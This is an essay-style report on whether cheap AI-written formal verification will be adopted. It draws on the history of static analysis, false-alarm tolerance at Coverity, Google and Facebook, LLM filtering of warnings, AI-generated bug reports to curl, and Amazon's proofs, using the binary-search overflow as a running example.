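# Will AI-written formal verification be adopted? The evidence from static analysis

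## Static analysis, formal verification and what counts as adoption

Static analysis and formal verification both check software without relying on test runs. A static analyzer is a program that inspects another program's code without running it and reports likely errors. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program, or a model of it, meets a specification for every allowed input. A specification states precisely what the program must or must not do. Both fields are old. *Challenges of software verification* (Ferrara, Arceri and Cortesi, 2024) traces the idea of proving a program correct to Alan Turing in 1949. It dates the logic of Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare, on which much later work builds, to the end of the 1960s.

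For most of that time, few people outside research wrote such proofs, because each one took a lot of skilled labor. Large language models now write them at a falling cost, and in *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects this to bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering. Several AI safety plans assume something similar. If proofs about software become cheap, will anyone use them? Static analysis is a reasonable place to look for an answer, because static analyzers also worked long before most developers used them.

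### A bug in binary search

Binary search, which finds a value in a sorted array, is a convenient test case for every method discussed here. The program keeps two positions, low and high, that mark the ends of the part still to be searched. It checks the element halfway between them, discards the half that cannot contain the value, and repeats. Programmers long computed the halfway position as (low + high) / 2. In the 1986 book *Programming Pearls*, Jon Bentley proved a program with this line correct and tested it. In *Extra, Extra*, Bloch (2006) reported that Bentley's program had a bug, and that Bloch's own version in Java's standard library had the same one. The bug had been in the Java library for about nine years before it broke someone's program.

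The formula is right for the integers of mathematics, which have no upper limit. An ordinary Java integer occupies 32 bits and stops at 2,147,483,647. A larger sum wraps round to a negative number, which programmers call an overflow. Take an array of 1.5 billion elements and look for a value in its upper half:

- At the first step low is 0 and high is 1,499,999,999. The midpoint is 749,999,999, and the search moves low up to 750,000,000.
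- At the second step the sum is 2,249,999,999. The computer stores it as −2,044,967,297, and half of that, rounded toward zero, is −1,022,483,648.

An array can't have a negative index, so a Java program stops there with an error. In C, the result is unpredictable. The fault occurs only in arrays of roughly a billion elements or more, which Bloch says were inconceivable in the 1980s but common at Google by 2006. One fix is to compute the midpoint as low + (high − low) / 2, which is mathematically equivalent and never exceeds high.

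### From lint to abstract interpretation

The best-known early static analyzer is lint, which Stephen Johnson wrote at Bell Laboratories in the 1970s for the C language. C compilers did not then check that a call to a function matched the function's definition, so programs crashed when programmers changed a function and missed some of the places that called it. *What sparked lint?* (Johnson 2017) describes how he used a half-finished compiler to print one line for every call and every definition, sorted the lines with a standard Unix tool, and reported the mismatches with a small program. Lint had a precedent in PFORT, Barbara Ryder's checker for FORTRAN programs that had to run on six different compilers. Johnson named lint after the lint trap in his clothes dryer.

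By 1978 lint also looked for unused variables, statements that could never run, and legal but odd expressions. Its methods were deliberately rough. To find variables that a program reads before setting them, lint compared where the two operations appeared in the file and ignored the order in which they would run. This was quick but sometimes flagged valid programs. Johnson (1978), in *Lint, a C Program Checker*, worried that if too few warnings point to real bugs, they "lose their credibility" and hide the important ones. Code from certain program generators could contain hundreds of harmless unreachable statements, which lint reported only if the user asked.

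Many analyzers still work by matching patterns. *Bug descriptions*, the manual for the Java analyzer SpotBugs, includes a rule for the binary search bug. The rule matches code that averages two integers by plain division, or by an equivalent shift, and uses the result as an array position. As described, it takes no account of the array's length. In a program that only ever searches seven elements, the sum of two positions cannot exceed 12, so the warning is a false positive, or false alarm, because the error it reports cannot occur. A program that averages two large numbers for some other purpose can also overflow, but the rule does not cover it. This is a false negative, a real error that the tool misses. A looser notion, the effective false positive, also matters a good deal for adoption. It is any warning that the developer chooses not to act on, whether or not it is technically correct.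 Lint's warnings about unreachable statements would have been of this kind.

A more advanced analyzer follows the paths that execution could take through a program. It might detect that a variable is empty along one branch and that a later line uses it. But the number of paths grows quickly. Thirty yes-or-no branches in a row allow about a billion, and a loop can allow any number. Some paths can never occur in a real run. SpotBugs has a rule for possibly empty values on a branch that might be impossible, but according to its manual, the tool can't decide whether the branch can run.

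Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in the late 1970s, replaces the separate paths with one coarse description that covers all of them. The simplest description is an interval, which gives only a smallest and a largest possible value for each variable. If an interval analysis of the binary search has no information about the array's length, low and high may each be anything from 0 to 2,147,483,646 inside the loop. Their sum may therefore reach 4,294,967,292, about twice the limit, so the analyzer reports a possible overflow. If the analyzer can determine that the array has seven elements, it computes a largest sum of 12 and reports nothing.

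Analysis of this kind can be sound, meaning that, given its assumptions, it misses no error of the kind it covers. Xie, Naik and colleagues use the word in the same way in *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*. The drawback of sound analysis is false alarms, as the repaired formula shows. Intervals don't record how low and high relate to each other, so the analysis allows high − low to be as large as 2,147,483,646. Half of that is 1,073,741,823, and adding the largest possible low gives 3,221,225,469, so the analyzer warns about correct code. An analysis that also tracks relations among low, high and the gap between them takes more computation, but it can prove that low plus half the gap never exceeds high.

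Much then depends on the assumptions. *Pentagons* (Logozzo and Fähndrich, 2009) presents a compromise between speed and precision that tracks the range of each variable and facts of the form "x is less than y". In the opening example, Logozzo and Fähndrich derive that a binary search from Microsoft's .NET library never reads outside its array. The search adds two positions and halves the sum, which can overflow if the array is large enough, about eight gigabytes in this case. The paper ignores overflows, as noted in a footnote, although Clousot, the analyzer that uses the method, does handle them. Across the core .NET library, the method proved 83% of array accesses safe in a little over three minutes. It could not prove the other 17% safe, though most of them may well be.

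*Clousot* (Fähndrich and Logozzo, 2010) describes a static analyzer that leaves overflow checking off until the user asks for it. By default, the tool checks only the conditions that programmers have written into their code, so as not to overwhelm them with warnings. It also assumes that two references point to different places in memory unless the code shows otherwise, an assumption the developers call optimistic. Such compromises are normal, and the manifesto *In Defense of Soundiness* finds that every practical whole-program analyzer with a claim to precision and scale is unsound.

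### Why no analyzer can be perfect

Better engineering cannot remove the trade-off entirely. Suppose an analyzer could always determine correctly whether a program can overflow. We could then take any program P that does its own arithmetic on integers of unlimited size, so that it cannot overflow, and add a final line that does. The new program would overflow exactly when P finishes, so the analyzer could also be used to determine whether P finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can solve this problem, called the halting problem, for all programs. Johnson ran into it with lint, because deciding whether a program ever calls the function that ends it amounts to the same question.

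In 1953, Henry Rice extended the result to every nontrivial property of what programs compute. An analyzer that handles all programs must therefore miss some errors, raise some false alarms, or sometimes fail to answer. It may still get everything right on a particular program, and a tool that accepts human help, as in formal verification, can go further.

### From specification to checked proof

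Although one failing input shows that a program is wrong, Meyer points out in *Getting a program right, in nine episodes* that showing it is right takes an argument covering every input. Formal verification builds that argument from four components. *Binary Search*, a tutorial for the Go program verifier Gobra, goes through them on the running example.

The tutorial starts with the specification, which requires the caller to supply a sorted array. The program must return a position where every element before it is smaller than the target and the element at that position, if there is one, is not. It must also report whether that element equals the target. This is a functional specification, a statement of what one particular program should compute. Static analyzers mostly check generic properties, which are requirements that apply to almost any program, such as freedom from crashes, overflow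 and writes outside the program's memory.

Next, the verifier needs a model of the program, which is a translation of the code into logic. The model must define what an integer is.

The proof uses a loop invariant, a fact that holds before the loop starts and that every pass preserves. Here, all elements before low are smaller than the target, and all elements from high onward are at least as large. Both regions are empty at the start, and each pass enlarges one of them. When low and high meet, the two regions cover the whole array, and the meeting point is the answer. The proof also has to show that the midpoint is a valid position. This looks easy because low is less than high, so their average is at least low and less than high.

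Last comes the proof checker, the program that accepts or rejects the finished proof.

The tutorial's final program computes its midpoint as (low + high) / 2, and Gobra accepts it. The sum cannot overflow there because the array has only seven elements, but Gobra checks for overflow only on request. Gobra's *Overflow Checking* turns the check on and makes the array as long as a 64-bit integer allows, and Gobra then rejects the midpoint line. For an array of 2,147,483,648 elements, Gobra reports an error if integers are set to 32 bits and none if they are set to 64. The easy step about the average holds for unlimited integers but fails for fixed-size ones, so a proof over unlimited integers is valid but misses the bug.

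A verifier that models the machine's integers finds the overflow in the midpoint calculation at once. SBV, a library that passes questions about programs to an automatic solver, produces a counterexample in which low = 2,147,475,456 and high = 2,147,483,646 give a midpoint of −4,097. It finds no violation in the repaired formula. Bentley had recognized the gap in general terms. Bertrand Meyer recalls in Communications of the ACM that Bentley called the original proof "still unfinished by some standards" and asked how one would prove the absence of, among other things, "word overflow".

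Verification tools differ in who finds the proof. In a proof assistant, such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Isabelle, a person or an AI system writes the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks each step. Other verifiers turn the program and its specification into formulas and pass them to an automatic solver, so the user supplies only hints. Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and Verus, a verifier for Rust, both work this way. In an example from Dafny's developers, the solver fails on a short program for whole-number square roots until someone adds a single loop invariant, and then completes the proof without further help.

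This convenience enlarges the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a proof to be reliable: the specification, machine model, proof checker and hardware. With a solver-based verifier, it usually also includes the translation into formulas and the solver. On the mailing list of Frama-C (2010), a verifier for C, a user welcomed the news that the faulty binary search no longer passed with a new version of the solver, so some earlier setup had evidently accepted it.

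### A ladder of adoption

In this report, adoption means regular use that changes what code is written, fixed or released. Because "people use this tool" can mean many things, the report uses six levels to classify cases.

| Rung | What has happened | In the case of binary search |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | Somebody has shown that the tool works on a chosen program | A tutorial verifies a textbook search |
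| Tried | A team has applied the tool to its own code | Developers scan their search code once and read the report |
| Run regularly | The tool runs as a matter of routine | Every change to the search code triggers the check |
| Acted on | Developers change code because of the results | Somebody rewrites the midpoint line |
| Able to block a release | Code that fails the check cannot ship | The old formula holds up the next version |
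| Demanded by customers or law | An outside party insists on the check | A buyer asks for proof that the search cannot overflow |

Regular runs usually happen in continuous integration, which automatically builds and checks every proposed code change. Results may also appear in code review, where a colleague reads and approves a change before it is added to the shared code. Adoption begins at the fourth rung. Buying a license shows only an intention to try the tool, and an analyzer that runs every night is still on the third rung if nobody opens its reports.

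Whether developers act on a warning depends partly on how much work the repair takes. In the Apache Lucene ticket *There are a few binary search implmentations in lucene*, a contributor to the open-source search library listed four methods with the faulty midpoint calculation and noted that the numbers would have to be very large to overflow. The ticket has the priority "Trivial", but the developers fixed the error anyway. Bloch's article prompted the fix, so the episode is not evidence for any analyzer, but it shows people correcting an unlikely error when the correction takes one line.

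A requirement to use verification is the highest level of adoption, but it does not imply the lower ones. Ferrara and colleagues list industry standards for cars, aircraft and medical devices that recommend verification techniques, and a recommendation is weaker than a requirement. Even when verification is required, a company can produce a report for the auditor without changing its code.

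## How many false alarms developers accept

### Coverity's first customers

Coverity is a static analyzer that a group of academics began to sell in 2002. By the end of 2009 it had about 700 customers, who together had more than a billion lines of code. Most of *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (Bessey, Block and colleagues, 2010) explains why the founders were wrong to assume that a tool that worked in the laboratory needed only "a pretty box".

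In the experience of Coverity's developers, when more than about 30% of the warnings are false, people ignore the tool and the real bugs get lost among the false ones. A checker is the part of an analyzer that looks for one kind of error, and Coverity aimed for less than 20% false warnings in its stable checkers. When its developers had to choose between finding more bugs and raising fewer false alarms, they usually chose fewer false alarms.

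The first few warnings matter most, because people tend to dismiss a tool if the first three or so are false. This was a serious problem for Coverity, which sold its analyzer through trials. An engineer ran it over a customer's code in the morning and presented the results in the afternoon. The code could run to tens of millions of lines, so there was no time to pick out the good warnings beforehand. The employee who had argued for buying the tool often had an enemy in the company, and a silly false alarm could embarrass that employee.

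Many of the warnings that customers called false were true. In one trial, Coverity flagged code that wrote one element past the end of an array, and a programmer wrongly insisted that the C standard allows this. Another programmer defended code that used memory after releasing it, arguing that nothing had claimed the memory in between. According to Bessey and colleagues, people who don't understand a warning usually label it false. They then trust the tool less, so they are more likely to label the next complicated warning false too. Coverity's founders had at first expected better technology to eliminate false positives, but they gave up on this idea when they saw that even correct warnings could start the cycle.

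Coverity also dropped checkers that worked. For many years it did not report concurrency errors, in which parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with each other, because they were difficult to explain, not because they were too difficult to find. The more analysis a warning depends on, the more of it the user has to repeat by hand before believing the warning. Coverity therefore used its most sophisticated analysis to suppress false warnings, since users did not have to follow that analysis.

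Customers also wanted the same results from one run to the next, even after changing their code and upgrading the analyzer. At one company, version 2.4 reported about 2,400 errors, and the staff fixed about half of them. Version 3.6 then reported 3,600. The manager was furious, partly because the upgrade seemed to undo the team's work and partly because the old version had missed so much. Coverity tried to keep such changes, which it called churn, below 5% per release. This limit ruled out many improvements to the analysis, and Coverity banned randomized methods.

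Before Coverity's analyzer could find any bugs, it had to locate and read the customer's code, which was surprisingly hard. Its first method relied on make, a common program for building software, but one potential customer had never heard of make. At another company, the analyzer misread a directory name, which caused the customer's own build process to delete every file on the machine. Programmers treat whatever their compiler accepts as valid C, but most compilers accept code that the official standard forbids. A large networking company had declared a function with two parameters of the same name in a file that much of its other code depended on. The company's compiler accepted the file, but Coverity's analyzer rejected it and could not check the code that depended on it. Coverity kept a full-time team on such incompatibilities and even bought old compilers on eBay.

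This evidence comes from one vendor's experience, as Bessey and colleagues acknowledge, and the 30% threshold is an impression from sales and support work. AI agents can probably take over the work of adapting a tool to an unfamiliar build system, since it is ordinary programming. It is less clear how they could help with another obstacle, a programmer who is sure that a true warning is false.

### Why most warnings are false when bugs are rare

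Bessey and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the share of warnings that are false. Statisticians usually use it for the share of correct items that a test wrongly flags. When bugs are rare, the two numbers are very different.

Suppose a program has 1,000 functions, 20 of which contain a bug. An analyzer detects 80% of the bugs and wrongly flags 5% of the correct functions. It then produces 16 true warnings (80% of 20) and 49 false ones (5% of 980), so about three-quarters of its warnings are false. To meet Coverity's target with 16 true warnings, it can produce at most 4 false ones, because 4 out of 20 is 20%. It would therefore have to wrongly flag at most about 0.4% of the correct functions instead of 5%, or about one-twelfth as many.

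| Functions with bugs | Bugs detected | Correct functions flagged | True warnings | False warnings | Share of warnings that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80% | 5% | 16 | 49 | 75% |
| 20 | 100% | 5% | 20 | 49 | 71% |
| 20 | 80% | 0.4% | 16 | 4 | 20% |
| 5 | 80% | 0.4% | 4 | 4 | 50% |

Detecting every bug hardly helps, as the second row shows. The analyzer in the last row is as good as the one in the third, but the program has fewer bugs, so half of the warnings are false. A team that fixes its bugs will therefore find the same tool more annoying over time.

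### Correct warnings that nobody acts on

In the table, a warning is true if it is technically correct. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* explains that Google's developers go by effective false positives instead. A correct warning counts against the tool if a developer misunderstands and ignores it, but a wrong one doesn't if it leads the developer to make the code more readable.

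Google allows up to 10% effective false positives for warnings that appear in code review, and none for checks that stop a program from compiling. In the example above, the analyzer could give only one false warning across the 980 correct functions and stay within the 10% limit. Even with no false warnings, it would exceed the limit if developers dismissed two of the 16 true ones (12.5%).

One of Google's checks warned programmers when they passed a function more values than it could insert into a text. The function accepts only %s as a placeholder. About once a week, someone complained that the warning was wrong. Each time the warning was correct and the programmer had used some other placeholder, so better analysis could not have prevented the complaints. They stopped after the team rewrote the message to state that the function accepts only %s.

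### What developers told researchers

Two studies asked developers directly. For *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013), Brittany Johnson, Yoonki Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Sixteen were professionals at a large company and four were graduate students with industry experience. The researchers asked about their past experience with analyzers, watched most of them use one, and invited them to sketch a better tool.

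All 20 participants thought that static analysis was worthwhile. But 19 complained that the results were hard to understand, 17 had trouble customizing the tools, and 14 criticized the output, a category that included false positives and the number of warnings. Some felt they could tolerate many false positives if the tool presented them better. With so few participants, the exact counts mean little, and Johnson and colleagues note that they spoke only to people who had already used such tools. Still, the interviews fit Coverity's experience that understanding warnings is at least as big a problem as their accuracy.

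For *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis* (2016), Christakis and Bird invited 2,000 randomly chosen Microsoft developers to take a survey, and 375 responded. They asked for the largest share of false warnings each developer would accept. Of those who answered, 90% would accept a share of 5%, 47% would accept 15%, and only 24% would accept 20%. If they meant it, an analyzer that only just met Coverity's target would give too many false warnings for about three-quarters of them.

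I doubt that these answers should be taken as firm limits, though, and other results from the same survey suggest why.

Only 9% of the developers had ever stopped using analyzers, most commonly because team policy changed, they lacked a suitable tool, or they moved to another team or company. Their biggest complaint was that the wrong checks were on by default, followed by bad warning messages and then by false positives. When Christakis and Bird made developers choose, 49.3% preferred fewer false positives and 50.7% preferred to find more real bugs.

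Developers' requests are also a poor guide to their needs. Christakis and Bird attributed 65% of 256 serious incidents in Microsoft's online services to reliability errors, but the developers in the survey had ranked reliability ninth among the problems they wanted analyzers to detect. In the same survey, 79% said they would add at least one kind of specification to their code in return for better results, but saying so didn't commit them to doing it.

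Some developers put up with far more false alarms than the survey suggests. In *Rising Tolerance For Static Analysis False Positives?*, O'Callahan (2017) asks whether the old rule still holds, and describes a very expensive tool that flags correct code seemingly at random but that its users consider worth the money for the bugs it catches. The acceptable rate probably depends on how much harm a missed bug would do and how long it takes to recognize a false alarm. In the Microsoft survey, 55% were more willing to accept false positives that were easy to recognize than false positives in critical code.

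### Language models as filters

Language models can now go through an analyzer's warnings and discard those that look false. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this at the Chinese technology company Tencent in *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*. They collected 433 warnings that Tencent's own analyzer had raised about its advertising software, of which Tencent's reviewers had found 328 (76%) to be false. Checking a warning took 10 to 20 minutes, so checking the false ones took 55 to 109 hours.

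A false alarm rate of 76% is far above the level at which Coverity saw trouble, yet Tencent uses the analyzer widely because it gives its developers no choice. They must review every warning before their code can be merged, and a second reviewer then checks their verdicts.

The most effective filter combined a language model with static analysis. The static analysis identifies the conditions that must hold for a bad value to travel from its origin to the place where it does damage. The model then uses the surrounding code to assess whether all these conditions can hold at once. Depending on the model, this removed 94% to 98% of the false warnings, leaving 7 to 20. Du and colleagues report that the filter kept most of the 105 real bugs. If it had kept all of them, 6% to 16% of the remaining warnings would have been false. All the methods they tried cost at most 12 cents per warning and took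 at most two minutes.

That would meet Coverity's target and perhaps Google's, but results may be worse on other code. Deshapriya, Licorish and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that many earlier studies used public data, which the models may have seen in training. They labeled four new sets of warnings by hand and tested three models on them. Scores varied widely between the sets. The best models scored between 0.52 and 0.96 on F1, which combines the share of false warnings a filter catches with the share of discarded warnings that are in fact false. If both shares are 0.52, almost half of the discarded warnings are real. Having several models debate, or asking one model repeatedly and taking the most consistent answer, rarely helped. Deshapriya and colleagues conclude that filtering with models works well only for certain types of warning.

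A filter can also wrongly discard a warning, and then nobody looks at the bug again. Even a sound analyzer is therefore no longer sound once a fallible filter screens its warnings. Because language models usually choose their words partly at random, a warning may disappear in one run and return in the next, which is the churn that Coverity's customers hated. A company could reduce the churn by storing the verdicts, but would still face it whenever it changed models.

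### AI-written bug reports

AI systems also look for bugs on their own, and open-source maintainers receive the results. The best-documented case is curl, a widely used program and library for transferring data over the internet. During 2025 its maintainers received more and more worthless AI-generated vulnerability reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, tried several remedies, according to LWN's coverage of a talk. A form with a question about AI use worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. Bans failed because anyone could open a new account. At the end of January 2026, the project stopped paying for reports and moved them to another platform. Stenberg (2026) called the move a mistake in *curl security moves again*, and in March the project returned to its original platform, HackerOne, still without rewards.

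By April the worthless reports had almost disappeared. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) wrote that 15% to 16% of reports described real vulnerabilities, at least as many as in 2024, and that almost every report involved AI. Contacts at more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, had noticed the same trend. Stenberg mainly credits better tools in etn.se's *New problem*, though the end of the rewards may also have discouraged some people.

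The reports got better, but there were also more of them to read. By May curl was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the rate of 2024, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes. At one report a day and a confirmation rate of about 15%, the maintainers still have to read about 25 reports a month that are not vulnerabilities. Coverity's customers could stop looking at its warnings, but Stenberg feels that curl can't ignore the reports, because some are right and attackers can use the same tools.

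The base rate of real bugs also matters. In May 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model scanned curl's 178,000 lines of code (Stenberg 2026, *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*). The model's report described curl as one of the most thoroughly tested and audited C programs, and the scan led to one confirmed vulnerability, according to heise.

In November, another Anthropic service, OSS-Scanner, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the maintainers judged five to be vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and one report was completely wrong, and its proposed patch would have created the vulnerability it described.

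Of the 45 reports, 4 had no bug behind them. That is a false alarm rate of 9%, which is within Google's limit for code review. If a bug that isn't a vulnerability also counts as a false alarm, 40 were false, or 89%, partly because curl had recently raised its bar for what counts as a vulnerability. No user had ever run into most of the bugs, and Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial. But a maintainer who had stopped reading the same scanner's reports before September would have missed one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time, which the scanner found that month and which could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine.

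### What a failed proof means

When a proof checker accepts a proof, there is no warning for anyone to dismiss. The difficulty arises when an attempt to prove something fails, because there are three possible reasons. In the case of binary search:

- The program has a bug. With the old midpoint formula and 32-bit integers, no proof exists because the sum can overflow.
- The prover is too weak. The repaired formula is correct, but a solver may fail to prove the search correct until someone supplies the loop invariant.
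- The specification is wrong. If a value occurs several times and the specification demands its first position, the proof fails for a program that is only supposed to return any one of them.

All three can look the same to a developer, who sees only a statement that the tool could not prove. Keeping the share of false alarms low is no easier than with static analyzers. Suppose an AI system tries to prove each of the 1,000 functions correct, with all the specifications right, and succeeds for 95% of the 980 correct functions. It fails on the remaining 49 correct functions and on all 20 functions with bugs, so 71% of its failures concern correct code. To reduce that share to 20%, it would have to prove 975 of the 980, or about 99.5%. A team that blocked releases whenever a proof was missing would also break Google's rule that a check must never stop correct code from compiling.

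An AI system can do much better if it also looks for a concrete input on which the program fails. In the binary search, the failed proof leaves open whether low + high can exceed 2,147,483,647. The AI system looks for such a case and finds an array of 1.5 billion elements with the target in the upper half. It writes a short program that builds the array and calls the search. The search crashes, so the developer knows the bug is real without having to trust the AI system or understand the proof.

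Running the whole program is important because automatic solvers can also produce misleading counterexamples. Suppose the loop invariant doesn't state that low is never negative. A solver may then report that low = −4 and high = −2 give a midpoint of −3, which is not a valid position. The fault is in the invariant. The search starts with low at 0 and only ever increases it, so no input to the program can produce these values.

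Suppose the AI system finds failing inputs for 16 of the 69 failures in the example. It can report these as bugs with no false alarms. The other 53 remain unresolved, including 4 caused by real bugs. The system doesn't have to show those 53 to developers as warnings. It can keep working on them, or list them as unproved for anyone who needs a complete proof.

Curl's experience suggests that failing inputs are already easy to produce. Stenberg used to consider writing a reproducer, a script that triggers the reported problem, a really complicated part of a reporter's work, but now says that it takes "just a prompt or two". In the guide to good reports that appears alongside *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg explains that a reproducer helps prove that a problem is real and that developers can turn it into a test for the repair.

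A failing input still doesn't show whether the program or the specification is wrong. The OSS-Scanner reports came with reproducers, but the maintainers still spent days deciding which ones mattered. Many recent reports to curl depend on strange combinations of options that nobody is likely to use. Similarly, a developer whose arrays never exceed a million elements may respond to the binary search report by adding that limit to the specification instead of changing the code. The proof would then succeed, and the warning would not return unless someone changed the limit.

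## How results reach developers during their work

Developers often ignore a warning shown in one place and fix the same kind of warning shown in another. The clearest records come from Facebook and Google, which both tried sending out lists of bugs before finding something that worked better.

### Infer at Facebook

Infer is a static analyzer for Java, Objective-C and C++ that Facebook acquired with the startup Monoidics in 2013. Many of the errors it finds involve several functions. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Code there called a function to get a date and used the result without checking it, although the function can return null, an empty value that makes the program crash. The null came from several calls further down, and Infer's explanation of the bug has 61 steps.

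Retracing such chains through tens of millions of lines for every change would take too long. Infer instead summarizes what each function needs and what it may return. The summary of the OpenSSL function records that it may return null. When Infer reaches a call to the function, it uses the summary instead of tracing the code again, so it can check a proposed change without processing the whole codebase. Facebook aimed for an average of 15 to 20 minutes per change, including the time to fetch and build the code. A run on a whole app can take more than an hour.

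At first Infer ran once a night on all of Facebook's Android code. Its developers looked through the results by hand and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the people who seemed best able to fix them. Almost nobody fixed the issues they were assigned, although Infer's developers believed that fewer than 20% of the warnings were false, which would have met Coverity's target.

Facebook then ran Infer on each proposed change and posted the warnings as comments in code review. The analysis and its false positive rate stayed the same, but developers fixed more than 70% of the reported issues. In an earlier announcement, Facebook gave a fix rate of around 80%. By 2019 developers had fixed over 100,000 issues reported by Infer before the code reached production.

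This surprised the Infer team but not Facebook's other developers. To deal with a bug from the overnight list, a developer had to stop working on one problem and recall the details of another. In code review, the developer already had the change in mind. The bugs on the list were also often unrelated to the developer's current work, and the person who had caused a bug might have left the company.

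The two fix rates don't isolate the effect of timing, though these explanations are plausible. The overnight list covered code that was already in the app, whereas in code review Infer normally reports only problems that the change introduces. It recognizes an old warning even if the line has moved, which also avoids some of the churn that annoyed Coverity's customers. An old bug has usually survived testing and some months of use, so the developer responsible for it has less reason to touch it. The sample of 20 to 30 issues is also very small.

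A list of alarms can still work if it is somebody's job to read it. Facebook's security analyzer, Zoncolan, has a separate interface where security engineers search all its alarms and pass the important ones on to product teams. According to Distefano and colleagues, Zoncolan detected 43.3% of the company's severe security bugs, more than either manual security reviews or reports from outsiders. Product engineers, by contrast, usually receive warnings about a change as tasks once it has been merged into the shared code, and Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) mentions that one engineer can easily have hundreds of tasks waiting.

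### Google's three attempts with FindBugs

Google had a similar experience earlier with FindBugs, the predecessor of SpotBugs. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes three failed attempts to make FindBugs part of developers' work.

In 2006, Google began running FindBugs on its entire codebase every night and showing the results on a dashboard. The tool found hundreds of bugs, but few engineers visited the dashboard, and those who did had trouble telling new warnings from old ones.

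The project's team then sorted the new warnings by hand and filed bug reports for the most important ones. In May 2009 hundreds of engineers took part in a "Fixit" week devoted to FindBugs. They reviewed 3,954 of its 9,473 warnings and filed bug reports for 44% of those, but fixed only 16%. Many of the warnings described real bugs that were not important enough to fix.

For the third attempt, the team posted FindBugs warnings in code review, as Facebook later did with Infer. This also failed. Too many of the warnings were effective false positives, and because developers could set their own filters, the author and reviewer of a change might see different warnings. Google dropped the integration when it replaced its code review tool in 2011. Code review is evidently a good place for warnings only if most of them are worth reading.

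### Compiler errors and Tricorder

Google had more success with the compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run. Google's developers ignored compiler warnings, so the compiler team made new checks produce errors, which stop the program from building. Before switching on a check, the team searched all of Google's code for existing violations and repaired them automatically. A separate tool split the repairs into small changes and sent each one to the code's owners. Of the surveyed developers who had received such a repair, 57% were happy about it, 41% were neutral and 2% were negative.

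The same surveys give a rough idea of how much a bug's age matters. Developers considered 74% of the issues that stopped their code from compiling to be real problems, compared with 21% of the same kinds of issues in code already in the codebase. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* attributes the gap to a survivor effect, because testing and code review have already caught the most damaging errors by then. The overflow in Java's binary search is an extreme example of an error that got past both.

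Checks that can't meet the standard for compiler errors go to Tricorder, the platform that shows analysis results in Google's code review tool. A check must stay within the 10% limit on effective false positives, be easy for any engineer to understand, come with guidance on how to fix the problem, and have the potential to improve the code significantly. Each warning has a "Please fix" button, which the reviewer clicks to ask the author to address it, and a "Not useful" button, which files a complaint with the team that wrote the check. If the "Not useful" clicks exceed 10%, Google turns the analyzer off until its developers improve it. Teams can add optional checks, but only for a whole project, so that everyone working on it sees the same warnings.

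In January 2018 Tricorder was analyzing about 50,000 changes a day. Reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day, and authors applied about 3,000 ready-made repairs. "Not useful" received 250 clicks a day, one for every 20 "Please fix" clicks. That ratio probably overstates how useful developers found the warnings, since a developer who ignores a warning clicks on nothing. Still, Google's management generally did not require anyone to use static analysis, so thousands of repairs a day represent real adoption.

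Tricorder also makes it clear that the code's author has to act, because reviewers usually withhold approval until the author has answered every comment, including the automatic ones. When a warning appears on a dashboard instead, no reviewer is waiting for an answer.

A ready-made repair makes a warning easier to act on, and this applies to verification as well. In Amazon Science's *How to integrate formal proofs into software development*, the company's verification team says that supplying patches along with bug reports is one of the most effective ways to win developers over. Before language models, automatic repairs were mostly limited to simple patterns, such as swapped arguments. AI systems can now propose a repair for almost any warning, although somebody still has to review it.

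### Proofs that run on every change

In principle, a proof can use the same channels. The computer rechecks it whenever someone proposes a change, and a failure appears alongside any failed tests. Amazon has done this since November 2016 with s2n, its library for TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. The first proofs covered the message authentication code, a random number generator, and the handshake that opens a connection between two computers.

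The company Galois, which worked on the proofs with Amazon, designed them to keep working after ordinary code edits. A solver works out most of each proof, so a programmer can often rewrite the inside of a function without changing the proof. The programmer does have to update it after adding arguments to a function, or adding fields to a data structure that affect the result. To save time, the team made the message authentication proofs cover only a selection of the message sizes that TLS allows. Those proofs take about ten minutes.

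At first this went very well. In a little over a year the proofs ran 956 times. The team had to update them only three times, and each time it finished before the code review did. But many of those runs involved changes to code the proofs didn't cover, and the initial work had taken three months for each of two components and eight months for the handshake.

The proofs covered about 200 lines of code in 2017 and nearly 3,000 by 2020. *Verification is Engineering* (Dodds, 2020) reports that this growth came with "a huge increase in code change and proof maintenance cost". The handshake code changed especially often. Its proof includes two backup specifications that the team never expects to change. These ensure that the proof still establishes the intended properties after a repair, so Amazon's developers can often repair the rest of it themselves.

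Larger changes usually needed an expert. Galois' *Proofs Should Repair Themselves* explains that if a programmer restructures the code beyond a certain point, the tools fail to re-establish the proof even when the new code is correct. Someone who knows formal methods then has to rebuild the proof's internal structure by hand. This is worse for the programmer than an ordinary false alarm, because it may hold up the change and the programmer can't fix it. Galois concluded that such proofs could not spread widely while experts had to maintain them.

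Verification can also make changes easier. Amazon spent four years building a verified version of the engine that decides who may access what in its cloud, and deployed it in early 2024. To add a feature, the team first proves that the new specification is compatible with the old one, then that the new code meets the new specification. *Formally verified cloud scale authorization* reports that the team has since changed the engine quickly and with confidence, though the people making those changes had also built the proofs.

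### Why a harmless edit can break a proof

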